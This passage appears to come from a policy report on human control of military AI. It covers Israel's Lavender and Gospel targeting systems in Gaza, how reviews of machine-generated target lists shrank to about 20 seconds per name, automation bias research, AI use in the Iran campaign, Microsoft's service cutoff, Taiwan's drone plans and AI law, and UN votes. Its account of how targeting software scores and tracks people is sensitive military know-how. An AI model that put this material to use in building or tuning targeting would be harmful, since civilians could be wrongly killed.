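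Ukrainian leaders never committed to human control when speaking to their own public. From the white paper onwards, they said at home that they wanted more autonomy and no limits on military AI, even while Ukraine was telling the UN that fully autonomous weapons were a danger. The restriction on final targeting came from the military side of the government, in a form the public cannot read. The ministers who could have defended it publicly mostly talked about moving past it.

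## How the volume of targets thinned human review in Israel's wars

In Ukraine, jamming led drones to take over more of the attack decision from pilots. In Gaza, people still approved air strikes, but they approved far more of them and reportedly spent much less time on each. Israel's pre-war statements at the UN covered autonomous weapons but not software that proposes targets. Israeli commanders said elsewhere that people would make the decisions when using such software, but some army officers have since said that they decided very little themselves.

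Demand for targets rose within days of the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told the cabinet that 1,500 targets had been hit from the air. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings. This account comes from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and is retold in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an essay that accuses Israel of genocide. If it is accurate, the need for approval was still limiting the bombing at that point. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or nearly 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the 51-day war of 2014.

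### From surveillance data to an air strike

The targeting process reportedly began with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call, describes Lavender as a machine-learning program that scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained the program on data about known members, and it then searched for similar patterns in everyone else's data.

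A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed their address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files, according to people interviewed by the Washington Post and cited by The Jerusalem Post. Most of these signs can have innocent explanations, particularly in wartime, when families flee and share phones.

The scores only rank people, so someone must decide how high a score must be for a person to count as a suspected militant. Lowering that threshold lengthens the list and puts more civilians on it. The Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025) argues that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the software works well.

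The army says it first used the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) operationally in 2021. The program proposes targeting buildings and other structures that militants may be using. The Washington Post's sources instead described it as an umbrella system that took in Lavender's estimates and that analysts could query. The army may have connected the two programs over time.

After an officer accepted a name from Lavender, other software linked the person to a family home. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted a targeting officer when the person seemed to have gone inside. Officers then estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, compared the estimate with the number their orders permitted, and chose a bomb. Under the army's procedures, an operational commander approves the strike.

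Lavender and the Gospel are targeting decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, because neither can launch an attack. This would be true even if officers approved every name without reading the file.

### What six intelligence officers described

+972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI in targeting. The article identifies them by initials at most. The journalists shared the accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) notes. They also obtained slides and video of a lecture by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The lecture is good evidence that such software existed, but the claims about how little officers checked depend on the interviews.

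The officers said that in earlier wars the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each man, find his house and work out when he was there. This worked when there were only a few dozen names. After 7 October the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's armed wing, including tens of thousands of junior men whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked.

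At first, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone.

The only remaining check on a suspected junior militant's identity was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". This check, made by listening for a male voice, could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

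B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. On days when names ran out, officers lowered the threshold, and the software sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers as a result. Another officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

The army also set in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. Sources said the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and that the army had several times accepted more than 100 deaths for a senior commander. B. remembered the junior limit starting at 15, falling to five and rising again. Common Dreams describes a limit that lasted only a few days, after which officers could order as many strikes as they believed were legal. The American general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, he needed special permission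 from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths saves time because an officer only has to compare the expected number with the limit. The law requires a harder judgment about whether killing this particular man is worth the expected harm to the people around him. That judgment may be different for a company commander than for someone who last wore a uniform two years ago.

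The officers' accounts differ in places. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, while others dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war and the largest expansion to some weeks later. The officers may have worked in different units. By April 2024, sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. E. thought the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah.

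### The army's replies

The IDF denied much of this in statements to +972 Magazine and the Guardian in 2024. It published its reply to the Guardian in full, and in June 2024 it released a longer explanation, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026.

| What the officers said | The army's reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
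| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as potential targets | It is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack | Whether officers used the database as a list |
| Officers could adopt its output without checking the intelligence | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it | Whether analysts followed this rule under pressure |
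| The army fixed in advance how many civilians could die | Commanders assess every strike individually, not by category | Whether the individual assessment could change the result |
| Army policy became more permissive after 7 October | Legal practice and policy did not change during the war | Whether the army widened the group it chose to attack within the same law |
| Aircraft dropped unguided bombs on junior militants' homes | Such bombs are standard and most munitions were precision-guided | Which bombs fell on these homes |
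| The army preferred to strike suspects at home | It rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes | Whether it had such a policy on a smaller scale |

The Israeli army told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. This denial is hard to accept as written, because in a lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said it had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021.

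The army has a better argument, which is that several people are involved in each attack. Intelligence officers identify targets, but a commander decides whether to strike them and receives legal and humanitarian advice. B.'s 20 seconds may therefore have been only a small part of the human attention an attack received. He himself said that permission to bomb depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm. But a lawyer or commander who weighs a militant's death against his family's relies on the finding that he is a militant. If nobody checked that finding properly at the start, later approvals would not have corrected it.

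Most of the replies describe what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed over accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

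The release of *NAZA*, a film named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* gives the army's side, reporting that trained air force and legal officers took part in decisions and that aircrews sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared. This shows close human control over some strikes. The article also says that when the army set a number of acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, it never meant the number to trigger automatic approval. That nearly confirms that such numbers existed, leaving disagreement about how officers used them.

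### Hours of review and wrong names

Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong and reviewers caught none of the errors, 3,700 people would remain on the list by mistake.

This is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed in error. The army did not review or attack everyone Lavender flagged, and there is no public figure for how many people it reviewed or attacked. The number flagged changed with the threshold and peaked at 37,000, and the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of how long he spent reviewing each target.

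The error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 wrong names. Lowering the threshold after the test would have raised the rate further. The test measured affiliation with Hamas, so it may have missed cases in which someone else was carrying a correctly identified man's phone. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

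Longer reviews would have been expensive but not impossible. The table assumes 100 analysts, each spending ten hours a day on nothing else.

| Time per name | Total hours for 37,000 names | Working days for 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 18.5 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 74 |

B.'s workload makes a lack of time a less convincing explanation for the short reviews. Even 99 names a day at 20 seconds each would have taken him only 33 minutes, though he may have had other duties. Another officer said it was not worth investing people and time in a junior militant, so the army accepted the software's margin of error. If he was right, the army chose to check junior militants' identities less carefully.

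### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its advice when they should not and to overlook problems it fails to flag, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it did not point out and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

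Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

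In a 2024 study closer to a military setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Giving army analysts a short introduction to a new AI tool could therefore make them more likely to over-rely on it.

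None of these experiments tested intelligence officers in a war, with commanders demanding more targets. But they suggest that even a careful reviewer with enough time would miss many of the machine's mistakes. If reviewers caught half of the 3,700 wrong names in the example, 1,850 would remain.

Automation bias probably explains only part of what happened in Gaza. B. said that his colleagues checked more at first and relaxed as Lavender kept getting targets right, which fits the experiments well. But according to the officers, the army then made the relaxed check its procedure. An analyst whose superiors tell him to check only the target's sex is following orders, and training him to be more sceptical would change little.

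B. also defended the software, saying that he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago" and that everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October. A machine's consistency could in principle restrain officers who want revenge, but here their superiors chose the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point to The National (2024). He warned against jumping to conclusions about Israel's AI and said that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules.

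### The wars with Iran

The joint American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026, started faster than the bombing of Gaza. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the American Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The average over that month, about 430 targets a day, was close to Israel's in the first weeks in Gaza. These totals do not show how many of the targets Israel selected or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

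A senior Israeli military official told ynet that the army's use of AI in the campaign was unprecedented and reached from the General Staff down. A system called Tashan finds missile launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire. The head of the army's AI unit said in All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war* that another system, LOCHEM, helped to set priorities and combine strikes into waves during a war with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israeli officials also described a new classified platform that searches many data streams for clues about the lives and movements of Iran's leaders.

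Different kinds of targets put different demands on reviewers. A launcher that has just fired is clearly a military target, though the crew may have only minutes to check for civilians before it moves. A country has few top leaders, so analysts can spend days on each one and are unlikely to mistake a cousin who has borrowed a leader's phone for the leader. The reported failure of review in Gaza came from a long list of obscure people, and nothing published so far shows that Israel produced a similar list for Iran.

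ynet's *The first AI war?* relayed foreign reports claiming that Israel used the Gospel and Lavender again in Iran. The army describes Lavender as holding data on operatives in the Gaza Strip, so it would have needed very different data to be useful in Iran.

US operations in the campaign raised the same concern about human review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armies were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

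The Israeli army has not publicly tightened its rules in response. In its October 2026 explanation, it said that an analyst must still assess each target and a commander must approve each strike, and it mentioned no new doctrine, inquiry or court ruling on Lavender or the Gospel. It told the Guardian in 2024 that "exceptional incidents" are thoroughly investigated, but an approval procedure that officers followed thousands of times may not count as an incident.

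### Microsoft withdraws some services

Israel's army buys cloud storage and AI services from Microsoft, so the company had some power to limit how the army used them. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had helped to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced an outside review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

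On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, which news reports identified as Unit 8200. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) cited mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. He did not accuse the unit of misusing AI to choose targets, but the decision affected the kind of data that a program such as Lavender needs.

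Microsoft's terms also require customers to practise responsible AI, including human oversight, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The summary does not cover whether the army met that condition in targeting. Investigators would have struggled to find out because they reviewed only Microsoft's business records and not the customer's data, an omission The Decoder criticises. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

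Intelligence sources said the unit planned to get around the restriction by moving the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An Israeli security official said preparations had been under way for weeks. Losing access still caused some difficulty. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on court filings in the American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. In them, Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, said it had been unable to open the original recordings of his calls since Microsoft blocked access.

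A supplier can therefore disrupt an army's work during a war, at least where the army has failed to copy its data. There is no evidence that Microsoft's decision slowed Israeli targeting or gave any reviewer more time. American pressure may have done more, if the officers were right that it helped end the mass strikes on junior militants' homes.

### Whether Israel kept its word

Before the war, Israeli commanders had promised that people would make the decisions, but only in non-binding remarks and writing. In a 2023 lecture, Col. Yoav said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions" and that the army strongly emphasized this. The commander of Unit 8200 had written in a 2021 book that software could produce tens of thousands of targets while people still decided whether to attack. Neither specified what a person had to know or examine before deciding.

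The argument that Israel kept this promise has some support. No one has shown that software launched a strike in Gaza by itself. The army's rules required an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander to take part, and the army has not weakened that requirement in any version of its public explanation. The evidence of hurried approval comes mainly from a few anonymous officers, who saw only parts of a large organisation and disagree about dates and numbers. Some strikes clearly received close attention up to the last seconds.

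However, reviewers make a decision only if they have some chance of reaching a different answer. An officer who could reject a name only if it belonged to a woman had almost no such chance, and the next reviewer had less to weigh because the permitted number of civilian deaths was set in advance. The officers' account also fits the army's own figures for the pace of strikes, Halevi's reported shortage of approved targets and the software shown in the lecture. Several of the officers defended the practice, which makes it less likely that they invented it to discredit the army.

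On balance, Israel reinterpreted its commitment in strikes on suspected junior militants during the first weeks of the war. The commitment's wording did not change and a person still approved strikes, but approval meant much less than it had for human targets in earlier wars. The officers said the army had authorised them to rely on Lavender's lists, so this was more than indiscipline. This conclusion would change if the army released approval records showing that analysts regularly opened the underlying intelligence and rejected names. Too little is known about the review of strikes on senior commanders, or about review in the Iran campaign, to draw the same conclusion there.

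The order of events suggests that the war was the main cause. Lavender dates from 2020, and the army first used such software in fighting in 2021, but for years it remained an auxiliary tool. Its role changed within weeks of 7 October, after the army had made every Hamas fighter a human target and the old procedure could not keep up. The ambition to reduce the human role was older. The commander of Unit 8200 had already written in a book that people were a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

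## Taiwan's statements and purchases under threat of invasion

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's army expects an attack and is buying weapons for one, but it has not yet faced the jamming that shifted decisions from Ukrainian pilots to drones, or the demand for targets that rushed Israeli reviewers. Taiwan's record therefore shows how the threat of war affects a state's commitment to human control before any fighting starts.

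Taiwan has made no promises about autonomous weapons in treaty talks. It lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and does not belong to the CCW, so it could not sign a new protocol. It is also outside the first Additional Protocol, which obliges its parties to review new weapons. Taiwan's commitments on human control are therefore domestic, and only its own institutions can enforce them.

### The assurance of 2024

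In 2024 the Ministry of National Defense set up a unit to bring drones and AI into the forces faster. Chuang and Ke report in *Taiwan prioritizes drones and AI in new defense technology unit* that military officials emphasised that AI would not operate as "autonomous killing machines" and that all attack orders would remain under human control. The article calls this a core principle of developing AI weapons.

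This is the weakest kind of commitment, since the officials are unnamed and the wording is a journalist's paraphrase. It sounds stricter than the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it covers all attack orders. But an "attack order" could mean a pilot deciding to hit one landing craft, or a commander sending 50 drones into an area of sea where the drones choose which ships to attack. On the second reading, Taiwan could use a weapon like the Harpy and still honor the commitment.

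Taiwanese officers discuss the problem in more depth than the assurance does. In a navy journal article, *「人工智慧ＡＩ」無人艦艇軍事倫理問題初探*, Captain Chen Chien-yuan asks what would follow if uncrewed vessels gained the authority to open fire on their own, and whether Taiwan should heed international calls to stop developing AI weapons. He leaves the second question open. Hsu, an officer in Taiwan's cyber command, lists the ethics of autonomous weapons and accountability for them among the challenges Taiwan has to consider in *The Military Use of AI*.

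These discussions have not produced a common rule for the forces. *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026) reviews nearly 50 articles on AI from Taiwan's military journals and the ministry's think tank. Experts in those articles complained that the ministry had no unified AI framework and that each service might build systems to its own specifications. They warned of duplicated investments, and Chao and Bresnick add that the services' systems might not work well together in a war. If the services also set their own rules on who approves an attack, the 2024 assurance could mean something different in the navy than in the army.

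### What the AI law says about defence

In a 2023 bar journal article, *人工智慧監管法律*, the lawyer Chen Chien-yu argued that Taiwan should include rules on autonomous weapons in its planned AI law. Chen pointed out that the EU's draft AI Act excluded systems made only for military purposes, and wanted Taiwan to regulate them. Chen proposed that every autonomous weapon be traceable to whoever made, controlled or owned it, and recommended the American directive as a model because Taiwan's defence ministry and its main weapons institute were already developing autonomous weapons.

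The legislature neither took this advice nor copied the EU's exemption. The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, does not mention weapons or the armed forces. Article 4 requires the government to follow several principles when it promotes AI, including that AI should "allow human oversight". Article 19 requires the government to assess the risks when it uses AI in its work and to adopt rules or internal controls for that use. Read literally, both articles apply to the defence ministry.

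A weapon with a human on the loop would satisfy a duty to allow oversight. A drone that searches for targets without a radio link fits that duty less well, because nobody can oversee it after launch. The ministry could argue that planning the mission is enough oversight. Under the act, the government should also avoid AI applications that unlawfully harm people's lives. This adds little protection for enemy soldiers, because the law of armed conflict already allows Taiwan to attack them.

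How much the act restrains the army depends mostly on the defence ministry. In July 2026 the digital ministry published an AI risk classification framework for other ministries to follow when they write their rules, but under Article 16 each ministry writes them according to its own needs. Chao and Bresnick report that the defence ministry intends to set up an "AI Governance Committee" to work on risk classification, verification and security monitoring. The ministry could include a rule on human approval in that work.

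### Rules for opening fire

In July 2024 Taiwan's defense ministry prepared rules-of-engagement cards for selected combat troops to carry in Han Kuang, the annual military exercise, according to the Taipei Times. One template identifies the people and equipment that soldiers may attack. The other explains distinction and proportionality and lists unlawful targets, such as medical staff, prisoners and wounded soldiers who can no longer resist. Officers wanted to find out whether troops could function without tight control from above.

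The cards are written for someone who is looking at the target. A drone pilot can apply them while the video lasts. After that, the drone can apply only what its developers have built into the software.

Taiwan had already loosened a different limit on force, an order that its troops act only if China struck first. In March 2024 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that the military had long since revised this order and would treat a Chinese aircraft entering Taiwan's airspace as if it had launched a strike, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. His successor, Wellington Koo, said in June that the response should be proportionate to the size of the attack. In December 2025 the ministry told lawmakers in a report that in a sudden attack all units would carry out their missions "without waiting for orders".

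These rules pass decisions to junior commanders rather than software, so they are compatible with the 2024 assurance, but they make keeping the assurance depend on more people. A lieutenant who has lost contact with headquarters may be the only person controlling a battery of drones, and may know little about what else is in the area.

The defence ministry's *ROC National Defense Report 2025* added a procedure for shooting down drones, a frequent problem around Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands a few kilometres from the Chinese coast. *Taiwan sets out new rules outlining when troops can shoot down drones* (Chung) lists four steps: identification and monitoring, alert and notification, safety confirmation, and defensive firing. The procedure suits a single drone that strays over a garrison in peacetime. Troops facing a hundred drones at once would have to rush the steps or let software perform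 them. Automating the decision to shoot down drones would be relatively easy to justify, as with Ukraine's interceptors. Unlike Ukraine's rule on final targeting, the procedure is published, so outsiders can check later whether the ministry has changed it.

### What Taiwan is buying

In 2024 the ministry planned to spend NT$50–60 billion on domestic military drones. In November 2025 the Cabinet approved a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion) over eight years, under which the ministry said it would use AI "to accelerate kill chains", according to the Taipei Times (2026). The itemised plan, released in April, included 208,200 coastal attack drones and 1,320 explosive boats. DIGITIMES reported that the number of drones was about four times the 50,000 in an earlier plan, and that some would dive into their targets while others would drop bombs.

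Opposition parties control the legislature, and in May 2026 they approved only NT$780 billion, for American equipment. Chao and Bresnick note that this cut the domestic technology programmes. The Cabinet then asked for NT$210 billion over six years for Taiwanese drones (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones*, 2026). On 27 August the legislature instead passed the opposition's version, which has a higher ceiling of NT$240 billion but provides the money through annual budgets of NT$40 billion (Militarnyi, *Taiwan to Allocate $7.5 Billion for Procurement of Domestic Drones*, 2026). Chuang's *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (2026) describes the whole framework as uncertain. A week after the vote, the Cabinet requested another NT$145.7 billion for drones and air defence (Janes, *Taiwan proposes USD4.6 billion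 addition to defence budget*).

| System | Number in the April 2026 plan | Funding after the May cuts | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal attack drones, made in Taiwan | 208,200 | Depends on annual budgets | Not stated in the plan |
| Explosive boats | 1,320 | Depends on annual budgets | Not stated in the plan |
| Altius-700M loitering munitions (US) | 1,554 | Probably covered by the May budget | Not stated in the plan |
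| Altius-600ISR drones (US) | 478 | Probably covered by the May budget | Not stated in the plan |
| AI-assisted decision-making tool, made in Taiwan | Redacted | Unclear | Redacted |

Legislators argued about money and about whether to buy Taiwanese or American weapons. Neither side's bill, as the press described it, set conditions on human control. The decision-making tool could raise the same problems as Israel's targeting software, but the public knows only that the ministry wanted it.

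Taiwan's forces were already training with some of these weapons. In September 2026 they held their first joint exercise with several types of attack drone (AsiaOne, *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push*, 2026). *US defense firm planning local drone production* (Wu and Chin, 2026) reported that in October the American company Kratos was seeking US permission for Taiwan to build the Mighty Hornet IV, a one-way strike drone that Kratos and Taiwan had developed together. Because Taiwan needs such permissions, Washington could make human control a condition of them, but there is no public sign that it has.

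Taiwan has described one coast guard system as fully autonomous. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reports that a university has simulated two groups of ten drones that would coordinate and carry out missions "without human intervention". The coast guard wants help against Chinese activity short of war, such as civilian ships damaging undersea cables. The drones would only need to find and follow ships for this, so the project does not contradict the assurance about attack orders. The same coordination software could later direct armed drones.

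The defence ministry's own priorities seem to favour speed. Its AI office opened on 1 October 2025, and TVBS News' *Taiwan military creates AI office to boost cyber defense* (2025) lists image recognition among the ministry's areas of interest. In *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025), published the same day, the ministry promised an AI-assisted battlefield management platform that would improve "engagement speed". The document also mentioned swarm coordination and autonomous navigation for underwater drones, but did not repeat the assurance about human control.

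### Why the strait favours weapons that act alone

The first argument for autonomy is that Taiwan might have little warning of an invasion. In its 2025 defence report, Taiwan accuses China of holding exercises without warning so that it can turn one into an invasion. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a ship sailing at 15 knots can cross it there in under five hours. However, loading an invasion fleet would take much longer and be hard to hide.

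If China invaded, Taiwan would try to sink as much of the invasion fleet as it could before the troops landed. Bryce Barros, an analyst at the think tank GLOBSEC, told Chen and Lu for *Taiwan to Strengthen AI, Drone Efforts for Military* that Taiwan needs longer-range air, surface and underwater drones to keep the fight away from the main island for as long as possible. Taiwan would face many ships at once, and China would attack the radio links and command posts that direct Taiwan's weapons.

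The number of ships is a weaker reason for autonomy than it seems. If 1,000 Chinese vessels put to sea and each took two minutes to check, a hundred reviewers could check them all in 20 minutes. Flying the drones takes more people, but if each flight lasts 20 minutes, about 330 pilots could fly 5,000 drones in five hours. Finding that many trained people would be difficult but not impossible for a military that, according to Chao and Bresnick, has filled only about 80 per cent of its posts.

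Jamming is a better reason for autonomy. A drone attacking a ship halfway across the strait has to stay linked to its pilot over 60 kilometres or more as it approaches a fleet that carries jammers. Fibre-optic cable could keep pilots in control near the beach but would be much harder to use that far out. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* concludes that fully autonomous weapons, able to finish a mission where communication is impossible, are "necessary" for an American defence of the island.

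The conclusion is too strong if "fully autonomous" means that the weapon also chooses its target. For decades, anti-ship missiles have been able to fly without a communications link toward a ship that a crew selected, then find it with their own radar. A drone could do the same if someone marked the ship before launch or before the jamming began. Taiwan would need drones that search for targets on their own only if it also lost the radars, aircraft and satellites that crews use to locate ships. China would certainly try to destroy or blind these in the first hours, so the case for such drones is serious, but it depends on how much of that network survives.

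### Warships and civilian ships

Software can identify military targets more easily at sea than in a city. A destroyer is a military object wherever it is, and there are no homes around it. Its size, shape and radar signals are also hard to disguise. A commander could limit drones to a defined area of water off a landing beach for a few hours, which would keep them away from most things they should not attack. But the law protects hospital ships, survivors in the water and crews that have surrendered, and a drone programmed to detect hulls may not recognise any of these.

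Civilian shipping is the larger difficulty. The strait is a major trade route, and fishing boats work on both sides of it. China's army has also practised moving troops and vehicles on civilian car ferries. A ferry carrying a tank battalion is a lawful target and one carrying civilian passengers is not, but the two may look identical on camera. If Taiwan let its drones attack only known classes of warship, they would spare ferries carrying troops as well as those carrying passengers. If it added ferries to the list, somebody would need other information, such as where the ship had loaded, to avoid attacking passengers.

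A surprise attack would make this worse. Merchant ships would leave the strait if they had several days' warning, and Taiwan could tell others to stay out. With only a few hours, many ships would still be there when Taiwan most wanted weapons that act on their own.

The advantage of fighting at sea would also be lost once Chinese soldiers got ashore, because they would be fighting among Taiwanese troops and residents. Most of the planned drones are for coastal attack, and a model that reliably distinguishes landing ships from trawlers would not help distinguish Chinese infantry from Taiwanese reservists.

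### China's position and the Shenzhen talks

China accepts human control in principle, but its definition of the weapons it would ban is very narrow. In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, it said the traits of unacceptable autonomous weapons included being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn beyond what people expected. An attack drone with an abort button would not meet that definition. In February 2023, more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding call for responsible military use of AI, according to Chen Chien-yu's article.

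President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the talks, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

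Bessent's wording would restrain very little in a war over Taiwan. He also described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". People would order both an invasion and the defence against it, and each side could then release drones that chose their own targets without breaking the agreement as he described it. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Taiwan took no part in the talks, and nothing in the remarks binds it.

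### Whether anything has tested the assurance

War has not tested Taiwan's assurance of human control. No Taiwanese crew has had to choose between losing a drone to jamming and letting it pick a target, and no commander has run short of approved targets during an attack. Exercises put some pressure on the rules, but a crew that waits too long for approval does not risk defeat.

Taiwan's promise of human control over military AI has faced only a slight test in peacetime. Taiwan has planned to buy attack drones in very large numbers, and its legislature has argued over them for months, but nobody in office appears to have withdrawn the promise or asked for an exception. That is some evidence of good faith, although keeping the promise has required almost no sacrifice, because it has not yet stood in the way of any purchase. There is no wartime practice yet to compare with the promise.

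Article 18 of the AI law gives the government until January 2028 to bring its rules into line with the law and to write new ones where none exist. If the ministry takes this literally, it will have to use more precise wording. A defence rule specifying what an attack drone must do when it loses its link would let outsiders check the 2024 assurance.

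## How Ukraine's and Israel's international positions moved, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Taiwan, Ukraine and Israel vote at the United Nations and belong to the CCW, so outsiders can follow how their diplomacy changed during their wars. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 22 months into Russia's full-scale invasion and 11 weeks after the Hamas-led attack on Israel. It has taken up the subject every year since. Because both wars had begun before the first vote, the votes can show how each government's position moved as its war went on, but not how it shifted from peace to war.

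### Four years of votes

All member states vote on a draft disarmament resolution twice, in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. Neither vote is binding, and none of the four resolutions restricts any weapon. The table shows how the states voted in the full Assembly for 2023 to 2025 and in the First Committee, on 29 October, for 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
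| Main request | A UN report on states' views | Consultations in New York | CCW to complete its draft elements | CCW to "advance to negotiations" |
| First Committee (yes–no–abstained) | 164–5–8 | 161–3–13 | 156–5–8 | 163–5–9 |
| Full Assembly (yes–no–abstained) | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | – |
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Did not vote yes | Did not vote no |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Did not vote yes | No |
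| United States | Yes | Yes | Did not vote yes | No |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Did not vote no |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Did not vote yes | Did not vote no |

Ukraine voted for the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* but abstained on the 2024 resolution of the same title. Israel abstained on both. In 2025, 164 states voted for another resolution with that title, but Ukraine and Israel were not among them. Each either voted no, as six states did, abstained, as seven did, or did not vote, as 16 did not.

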